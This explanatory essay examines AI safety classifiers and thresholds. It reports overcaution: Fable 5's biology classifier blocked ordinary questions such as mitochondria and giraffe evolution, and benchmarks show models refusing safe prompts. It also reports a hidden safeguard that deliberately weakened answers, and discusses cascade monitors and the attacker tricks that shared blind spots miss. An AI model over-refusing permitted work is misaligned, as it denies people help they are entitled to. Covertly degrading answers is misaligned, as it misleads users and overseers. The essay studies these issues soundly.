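Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could differ widely between users. If one user in 20 is a biologist, the safeguards could be interrupting nearly every biologist's session and almost nobody else's.

According to Silicon Canals, testers at The Verge and Business Insider found that questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and even "What are mitochondria" went to the older model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported blocks at the start of new sessions where the only input was "Hello". This may be because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and saved memory, so a disease modeller's project files could trigger them before the user asks anything.

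mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, a newsletter on biological defence, reported getting no help from Fable 5 with anything related to biology, including interpreting data from a chemical analysis. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported.

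A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, quantified these complaints using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

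Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, which suggests a true block rate above about 80% for ordinary biology, even allowing for chance. There is much weaker evidence that school biology was blocked more often than virology, the finding the write-up emphasises, because with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

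The substitutions also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, which some evaluators used, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

One group of Fable 5's safeguards was initially hidden from users, who got deliberately weakened answers when the model detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, it apologised and made these interventions visible within days. Hidden interventions are deceptive, and they also conceal false positives. A user who gets a poor answer to a harmless question has no reason to suspect a safeguard and report it, so the developer doesn't receive the complaints it needs to correct the classifier.

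### The August rewrite

Part of Anthropic's caution was in how it defined a harmful case, not only in where it set the threshold. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what to block and what to allow. A classifier trained on rules that cover nearly all biology is working as intended when it blocks a question about giraffes. Raising the threshold would have been quick, but it would mostly have let through the requests that looked least like biology, whether or not they were safe.

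Anthropic therefore spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe benign uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August Anthropic announced that in its tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model had dropped by about 85%. Users could now expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and clinicians would get more help. (Fable 5 had been offline from 12 June to 1 July because of a US government order.)

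Neither the launch announcement nor the August post gives a miss rate for the biology classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which is compatible with any loss of sensitivity from negligible to serious. A drop in flags doesn't show how large the loss is. In the running example, going from setting B to setting A cuts flags by 95% but increases misses tenfold, while a classifier that has learned a better distinction might cut flags by as much without missing anything more.

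If the new version still catches everything in the categories Anthropic wants to block, and users ask similar questions, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the original fallbacks were for requests Anthropic now considers acceptable. So under the new definition, the original classifier's PPV was at most 15%. It could be much lower, because the remaining fallbacks include requests in the new, smaller safety margin.

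Anthropic has published more about its cybersecurity classifiers. In one test, Fable 5 had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The miss rate of 0.7% is uncertain because the attempts involved only 41 different flaws and so were not independent. The test also did not include efforts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that its classifiers "fully saturate" a broader test of harmful cybersecurity requests. An equivalent test for biology would let outsiders compare the drop in false positives with any rise in misses, though publishing its details could help attackers.

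### The position in late 2026

Fable 5.1 arrived in September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. In cybersecurity, Anthropic again redefined what to block. It began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocked searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often carry out. It kept a wide safety margin because the model had become more capable. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Anthropic's less capable models do.

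Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers all three versions up to Fable 5.2 and still calls the safeguards "intentionally broad". A large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including those on virology, toxicology and drug design, go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development, although a verification programme gives some life scientists access to models with fewer restrictions.

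False positives can also cost users money. When a biology classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The same charge applies to researchers whose harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic says biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

### Training a model to refuse

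A model can learn to refuse from examples of requests paired with refusals, or from rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a helpful answer to a harmless request, 0 for any refusal and $-H$ for an answer that assists with harm. The usual threshold formula then applies, with $H$ as the cost ratio. If $H$ is 99, the model learns to refuse any request that seems more than 1% likely to be harmful. If the grader also deducts 1 point for refusing a harmless request, as much as a helpful answer earns, the threshold rises only to about 2%.

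A model trained this way can avoid penalties by finding features that predict them, without working out why a request is harmful. Individual words are among the easiest features to find. Suppose a training set has 100 requests that contain the word "kill", of which 95 are harmful. Refusing all of them loses only the 5 points for answering the harmless ones, so the model gains little from learning to recognise those. In ordinary use, nearly all requests with that word may be about weeds, bacteria or computer processes, and the model will refuse those too. Training on more harmless examples that contain alarming words would reward the model more for learning the difference.

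The separate classifier can make a model more cautious in the same way. If a developer used the launch version of Fable 5's biology classifier to grade a model's answers during training, the model would learn to refuse questions about mitochondria. Correcting the classifier later would not change the model until someone retrained it.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to measure this kind of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without Meta's cautious standing instructions, full refusals fell to 14%, so the instructions caused much, but not all, of the problem. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to models relying too heavily on particular words.

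OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, expanded the idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts, with a harder subset of about 1,000. It also included 600 truly harmful prompts, so that a model could not do well by answering everything. Across the models tested, rejection rates for harmful and harmless prompts had a correlation of nearly 0.9. Most developers had apparently made their models safer largely by making them refuse more prompts of both kinds.

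### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent models refuse far less than earlier ones. Anthropic tests its models on harmful and harmless prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table uses results from the Fable 5.1 system card, first for the model alone and then with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful prompts assisted: alone | With instructions | Harmless prompts refused: alone | With instructions |
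|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from XSTest, whose prompts were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. But they no longer show a simple trade-off between models. Sonnet 5 refuses harmless prompts most often but isn't the safest, and Fable 5 does better than Opus 5 on both measures when neither model has the instructions.

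The instructions make every model safer but also make it refuse more harmless prompts. For Fable 5.1, they prevent 4.9 harmful responses per 100 harmful prompts and add 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If one in 100 sensitive requests is harmful, the instructions are worthwhile as long as a harmful response is more than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal. For Sonnet 5, it must be more than about 37 times as bad. Both thresholds are low for requests that could lead to serious harm.

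The benefit can be especially large in long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time on its own and 96% on claude.ai. Refusals of harmless questions on the same subject rose from zero to 0.45%. The long-conversation tests were small, with a margin of error of up to 14 points, but the 38-point improvement is much larger than that.

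Anthropic's over-refusal rate of 0.01% is compatible with the outside test in which Fable 5 blocked 36% of harmless academic questions, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of harmless prompts, across many subjects, that the model declined to engage with. A biology question that a classifier diverts to another model can still get an answer, so it presumably doesn't count as a refusal. A developer can therefore report almost no over-refusal while its best model is unavailable for an entire field.

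The reliability of a low refusal rate also depends on how varied the harmless test cases are. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a rule-based screen for plans to edit human genomes, which refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the rule of three puts the true rate of false refusals below about 1%. But the researchers generated all 288 from three templates, and they point out that the upper limit is 63% if each template counts as one case. Testing a chatbot on hundreds of harmless questions written to the same pattern would similarly make its false refusal rate seem more precisely known than it is.

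### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training usually teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. This works badly when the same words could come from someone with good or bad intentions. OpenAI gave the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which either a display technician or someone building a bomb might ask. A model that misjudges the intention either insults the technician by refusing or gives the bomb-maker detailed help.

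In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a different method, called safe-completion training, with its GPT-5 models. The grader judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the acceptability of the request. A response can earn credit for helping directly within safe limits, or for explaining what it can't provide and suggesting an alternative. The reward multiplies two scores:

$$\text{reward}=\text{helpfulness}\times\text{safety}.$$

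The scores in this example are invented:

| Response to the firework question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General principles and where to find professional standards | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A bare refusal now scores poorly even if the person asking is malicious, so the model has an incentive to look for a useful answer that would be safe to give to anyone.

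OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained with safe-completion training, with o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse. It also trained two versions of one model, one with each method. It reported that safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use requests and more helpful overall, and that their remaining mistakes were less serious. The controlled comparison between the two versions is the stronger evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

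Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not by itself make a model very cautious. Suppose a detailed answer would be fully helpful but has a probability $p$ of receiving a safety score of zero. Its expected reward is $1-p$, compared with 0.6 for the general answer. To maximize expected reward, the model should give the detailed answer unless $p$ exceeds 0.4. That threshold is appropriate if a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For catastrophic risks, the grader would have to give low safety scores to answers that are only slightly suspicious, or the developer would need a separate classifier.

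A partial answer can also include harmful detail. On its own, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless prompts in Anthropic's tests, but it assisted with harmful ones more often than the other models. Anthropic found that it tended to decline the specific request and then give related practical information. In one case it would not name a drug dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic counts such responses as failures, although many of them discouraged drug use and some public health workers would consider the advice useful. Someone still has to decide which details are harmful when judging answers instead of requests.

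### Is temporary over-refusal acceptable?

The best argument for starting with broad safeguards is that over-refusal is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Anthropic could restore access to basic biology in August, but it could not have recalled help it had already given to a weapons programme. Early false positives can also be used to improve the classifier, and Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days partly to find them. A person whose question about lab results goes to an older but capable model usually still gets a good answer.

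The August figures don't measure how much worse an answer the user gets when a false positive sends a request to the weaker model instead of Fable. The difference is close to zero for a question about mitochondria, but it may be large for designing a drug or interpreting an unfamiliar experiment. Those harder requests are still mostly blocked because the same abilities could help someone make a weapon.

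Suppose that 85 of 100 fallbacks at launch were everyday questions that each lost 1 unit of value, and the other 15 were legitimate research questions that each lost 50. The total loss was 835 units. Removing the everyday fallbacks would reduce the count by 85% but recover only about 10% of the lost value. The real proportions are unknown, but a count of fallbacks will overstate the improvement whenever the easiest cases to release are also the least valuable.

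Some of the withheld help would have prevented harm. An answer to a blocked request might have helped a doctor understand an unusual case, a public health team model an outbreak or an engineer fix a vulnerability before an attacker found it. As in suicide prediction, such losses limit how high the cost ratio can be set. They are also harder to see than misuse, because nobody can identify the patient who would have been treated sooner.

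How long the restrictions last therefore matters as much as how broad they are. Two months of poor access to help with basic biology, partly while the model was offline anyway, is a modest sacrifice for avoiding even a small chance of catastrophe. The restrictions are harder to justify for professional researchers, who in late 2026 still can't rely on the public Fable models. Setting a review date and publishing estimates of both error rates would make it easier to tell whether the safety margin is temporary.

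## How publicised misses and legal liability move thresholds

When Fable 5 blocked biologists' questions, the biologists noticed at once and complained publicly, and Anthropic narrowed the block within about two months. Most false alarms are less visible. If a safeguard sends a harmless user's name to the police, the public seldom hears about it, and the user may never learn why the police visited. A miss that ends in a killing can be tied to a specific person and date, and it sometimes leads to a lawsuit.

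### The costs that decision-makers feel

The expected-cost rule counts the full cost of each error, whoever bears it. The people who set a threshold respond mainly to the part that reaches them through lawsuits, headlines and complaints. If they feel a share $v_{FN}$ of the cost of a miss and a share $v_{FP}$ of the cost of a false alarm, they act on a cost ratio of

$$r_{\text{felt}}=r\cdot\frac{v_{FN}}{v_{FP}}.$$

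Suppose the company in the running example has chosen setting A, based on a cost ratio of 10,000. After a publicised miss, its managers give misses three times as much weight as before, even though they have not raised their estimate of the damage a miss does. They now act on a ratio of 30,000. Setting B has the lower cost above a ratio of about 21,000, so they switch to B and accept about 19,000 more false alarms a day.

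Another publicised miss will push the threshold down again, while the extra false alarms affect thousands of people who don't know about each other. But a company can also start out too tolerant of misses. If none has come to light, it may worry about privacy complaints and give little thought to attacks that nobody would trace back to it. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, a law firm representing victims' families, asks whether OpenAI's policies considered the risk of not reporting or only the risk of over-reporting.

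### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to consider both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral. The classifier had therefore detected the account, and the miss happened at the much higher threshold for referral. The shooter later opened another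 account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name.

The decision became public ten days after the shooting, when the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Within a week, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its safety procedures quickly or face legislation, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026).

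In her letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. She said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", she wrote, which was before the shooting, so Tumbler Ridge can't be the only reason for the change. OpenAI was already under pressure in 2025. When it explained that year that reviewers could report imminent threats to the police, the media were covering violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to Gizmodo.

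OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller team investigates escalated cases using structured criteria, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

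### The lawsuits and OpenAI's denials

The parents of a girl critically wounded at the school sued in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Seven families sued in California later that month, and thirty people who were at the school sued in September.

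*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the team's head was involved in the decision and said that public relations played no part in it. Both sides agree that OpenAI considered a referral but disagree about what its investigators concluded, who made the decision and why.

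British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit in the same federal court on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th suit there over the shooting. No court has yet tested any of the claims.

More evidence should soon be available. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, but a judge ordered their release on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The conversations may show how strong the warning signs were, but they can't show how many harmless users write similar things.

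### Two hundred referrals without a baseline

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome or place. An increase from 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025 would probably mean that the threshold had fallen a great deal, while an increase from 180 would mean that the more flexible criteria had changed little. Growth in the number of users or in violent conversations could also raise the count without any change in the threshold.

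The number of referrals also doesn't show their PPV. Two hundred referrals could include 150 people who were about to hurt someone, or only five. Police outcomes would help estimate the PPV but wouldn't fully determine it, because a successful intervention leaves no attack to confirm the referral, and an innocent person may still spend time in custody.

OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as examples. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues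 that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those dates put his arrest in June, before the third quarter began, so the referral is not one of the 200.

Another referral looks much more clearly justified. A South Korean news report, 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and planned to wait for her in a gym's car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty. His lawyer said he owned no guns, so even here nobody can be sure he would have attacked her.

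These two cases can't be treated as representative, since mistaken referrals are much less likely to reach the news. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Outsiders could judge the threshold only if the reports included the number of referrals in each quarter, how many of them the police considered unfounded, and how many known attackers had accounts that OpenAI flagged but did not refer.

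### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also alert someone who knows the user. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the adult might need support.

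These alerts can have a lower threshold because a mistaken one usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit. Another advantage of a trusted contact is that the user chose that person. A parent may be the wrong person to alert if a teenager's distress comes from abuse at home, and fear of an alert may keep some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot at all.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it reported at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If every user had a linked contact and the system sent a false alert about one user in 10,000 each week, it would send 80,000 false alerts weekly.

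OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low estimates. Its estimate for messages was 0.05%, so a checker that wrongly counted one harmless message in 1,000 would triple the reported rate. Halving that error rate would then cut the reported rate by a third, and users would appear to be getting better. It is therefore hard to tell whether a rise in alerts reflects more distress, a more sensitive detector or a lower threshold.

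After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI also broadened its grounds for caution. The October post says that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI will also restrict detailed information about past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their reason for asking. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even without signs of violent intent. The post doesn't give the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned.

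### England after the death of "Baby P"

English child protection offers a longer record of what can happen after a publicised miss. Peter Connelly, whom the press called Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months, after prolonged abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times. When the trial ended in November 2008, newspapers campaigned for the sacking of the social workers involved, and a government minister removed the borough's head of children's services. (The Court of Appeal later ruled that she had been treated unlawfully.)

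A local authority in England can ask a court for a care order if it believes that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. The order may lead to the child's removal from home. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these cases, publishes the number of applications.

| Year ending in March | Care applications, approximate |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 6,500 |
| 2010 | 8,800 |
| 2012 | 10,200 |
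| 2017 | 14,600 |

Applications rose by more than a third in the first full year after the trial. Part of that was probably a rebound, because applications had dropped after the government raised the court fee from £150 to more than £4,000 and changed the procedure in 2008. The later increase has other possible causes, including cuts to family support services and greater awareness of sexual exploitation.

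Cafcass asked children's guardians, who represent a child's interests in court and are independent of the local authority, whether the extra applications were warranted. The guardians thought most of the applications made just after the trial were justified and many were overdue. In a follow-up on applications from November 2011, they saw no alternative to court in about 85% of cases. This suggests that the old threshold for court action had been too high. But the guardians had also heard about the publicised case, so their own criterion may have shifted too.

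The evidence is less favourable at an earlier stage, when social workers investigate whether a child is at risk. If they conclude that the child may be suffering significant harm, they call a conference to agree on a protection plan. Government statistics give these approximate figures:

| | Year to March 2010 | Year to March 2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 89,000 | 198,000 | 109,000 |
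| Conferences | 44,000 | 79,000 | 35,000 |
| Conferences per 100 investigations | 49 | 40 | 32 |

The last column, which is the fairest test of a lower threshold, shows that only about a third of the additional investigations led to a conference, compared with half of all investigations in 2010. Some of the other two thirds may have brought families useful help, but many put parents through a frightening inquiry that found no need for a protection plan. Still, if even a small share of the roughly 35,000 additional conferences a year protected a child from serious abuse, many children benefited.

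Nobody has shown whether the lower threshold saved lives. Killings of children are so rare that even a worthwhile reduction would be hard to detect in national figures, as with suicides in the REACH VET programme.

### Laws that punish only one kind of error

Legislators can make failing to report more expensive for a company than reporting by mistake. A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. Since 2024, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for later ones. The statute has no penalty for reporting harmless material by mistake, and a companion section protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports.

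Suppose that preparing a report costs a provider $5, and that each item of real abuse material it fails to report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an $850,000 fine. Reporting is then the cheaper choice for the provider whenever

$$p>\frac{5}{0.001\times 850{,}000}\approx 0.6\%.$$

A provider that followed this calculation would send reports that were 99% likely to be false. The formula leaves out the harm to the people reported and the burden on investigators who read the reports. The statute doesn't demand so low a threshold, because it covers only apparent abuse material that the provider knows about. But a cautious lawyer has little reason to advise against a doubtful report, and over-reporting can be extreme. Amazon later confirmed only 0.4% of its training-data reports.

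A false report can seriously harm the person it names. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures and the police investigated him. They cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, but gives no count of referrals over violence. These reports were over 300 times as frequent as the police referrals OpenAI announced for the following quarter. The legal duty explains part of the difference, but illegal images are also easier to identify than violent intentions, and OpenAI can submit several reports about the same user or file.

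No equivalent statute covers threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposes the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A law that copied 2258A would probably produce many more referrals for the police to sort through. Legislators could limit this by defining the required evidence narrowly and making companies publish how many of their referrals proved unfounded.

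The lawsuits could create a similar duty without new legislation. As Sharma explains, British Columbia relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. No court has applied that duty to an AI company, which would have to judge hundreds of millions of strangers rather than the few dozen patients a therapist knows well.

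Such duties can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from a single study comparing US states, but chatbot users could also stop confiding.

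Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. The statute on abuse material does not require providers to search for it, so a company that never scans its files is less likely to know about anything it must report. British Columbia claims that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If courts accept that claim but impose no duty on companies that never monitor their users, the legally safest policy may be not to monitor.

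### When a miss shows that the threshold was wrong

Changing a threshold after a publicised miss can be a sensible response to new evidence. How much a company should learn from one miss depends on how many it expected. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its referral policy misses one deadly attack every hundred years on average, and a 10% chance that it misses one every two years. If it misses an attack within the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 81%. If the two possible rates were instead one and two misses a year, with the same initial probabilities, a miss within the first year would raise the probability of the higher rate only to about 13%.

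Lawsuits can also correct a cost ratio that was too low. The victims of a missed attack are often strangers to the company, so without liability it may bear very little of the harm. How much it bears depends on the court. According to Barrie 360, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers chose to sue in California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. They also said the largest punitive award in Canada's history was $1.5 million. An award of that size is too small to affect a threshold at a company as large as OpenAI.

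The details of a miss can show what to fix. In this case, they suggest that requiring evidence of imminent planning excluded someone who turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI says its newer criteria would include her. She also opened a second account without OpenAI noticing, a problem that no referral threshold would have solved. It's unclear whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

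A company can test a new threshold on old cases. In March, Osman (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister had asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the police, and that Altman had told him such reassessments were already under way. The reassessments would find people who may still be dangerous and show how many accounts the more flexible criteria cover. Suppose the criteria covered one account whose user later attacked someone and 2,000 accounts whose users did not. If police visits prevented one in five such attacks, the new criteria would require about 10,000 visits for each attack prevented. That might well be acceptable if most visits were brief and harmless, but much less so if many ended in weeks of detention or in involuntary hospitalisation, which can itself raise the risk of death.

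## Two-stage review and graded responses

A company that lowers its threshold after a publicised miss can send its flags to a second, more precise classifier and act only on those the second classifier confirms. This sequence is called a cascade. The first stage limits how many dangerous cases the company can catch, and the second mostly determines how many harmless ones it acts on.

### How the error rates multiply

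Suppose the company in the running example adopts setting B and passes the flagged cases to a second classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting B, then second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged per day | 9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Harmless conversations flagged per day | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% | 94% |
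| PPV | 0.9% | 0.05% | 4.5% |

Reviewers now see about 209 conversations a day, which is seven hours' work for one person, instead of 20,000. The cascade makes fewer errors of both kinds than setting A, so it is better at any cost ratio, as long as the second classifier takes little compute. It catches half a case a day fewer than B alone, but raises 19,800 fewer false alarms. B alone is therefore better only if a miss is more than 40,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

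Even then, reviewers would have to read B's 20,000 flags attentively. If they recognised 95% of the true flags in the cascade's short queue and 70% in B's long one, the cascade would catch 8.9 dangerous conversations a day and B 6.9. As Sorkin and Woods argued, the best threshold for an alarm depends on the person who responds to it.

In general, if the first stage has sensitivity $s_1$ and false positive rate $f_1$, and the second has rates $s_2$ and $f_2$ *among the cases that the first stage flags*, then

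$$s=s_1 s_2,\qquad f=f_1 f_2.$$

The likelihood ratios multiply too. A flag from setting B raises the odds of harm about 50-fold and confirmation raises them another 95-fold, for a combined increase of about 4,700-fold. To match this, a single classifier with a sensitivity of 94% would need a false positive rate of 0.02%.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

The second stage needs a 1% false positive rate on the harmless conversations that setting B flags, which look more like attacks than ordinary conversations do. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of legitimate security requests that resembled attacks. A designer who relied on the first figure would expect the second stage to pass on 60 false alarms a day. At the second rate, it would pass on 2,800, more than setting A produces.

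The effect of shared misses depends on how the company combines the two verdicts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In confirmation, the second stage checks the cases the first stage flagged, and both stages must flag a case. In screening, the second stage checks the cases the first stage passed, and a flag from either stage is enough.

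When a second stage must confirm the first stage's flags, overlap between their misses does not reduce the share of attacks caught. Stages that miss 1% and 5% of attacks jointly confirm 94% if their misses are independent, and 95% if the second stage misses everything the first does. But the second stage can never recover an attack that the first missed.

Screening can catch dangerous conversations that the first stage missed, but when the first stage is already sensitive, it catches few and raises many false alarms. Running the second classifier on the 980,000 conversations that setting B passes would add at most 0.1 catches a day and about 9,800 false alarms. Screening is more useful against unexpected attacks. Suppose attackers find a trick that adds ten dangerous conversations a day, and the first stage passes all of them. A second stage that recognises the trick would find nine or ten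 of these, but one with the same blind spot would find none, and the company might take this as proof that the first stage was working. Only large random audits by people would then have a chance of revealing the problem.

### Cheap probes backed by larger classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of a cascade. The first stage is a probe that uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, so it can flag a lot of harmless traffic without users noticing. A classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then evaluates the escalated exchanges, and the final score weights the probe's and classifier's scores almost equally.

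Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month in shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. The cascade used about one-fortieth as much computing power as an earlier design that ran one larger classifier on everything.

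Real traffic can't show how many attacks the system missed. In tests, people trying to break it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade without a probe. These counts are too small to show that the newer system is safer, but they give no sign that the savings weakened it.

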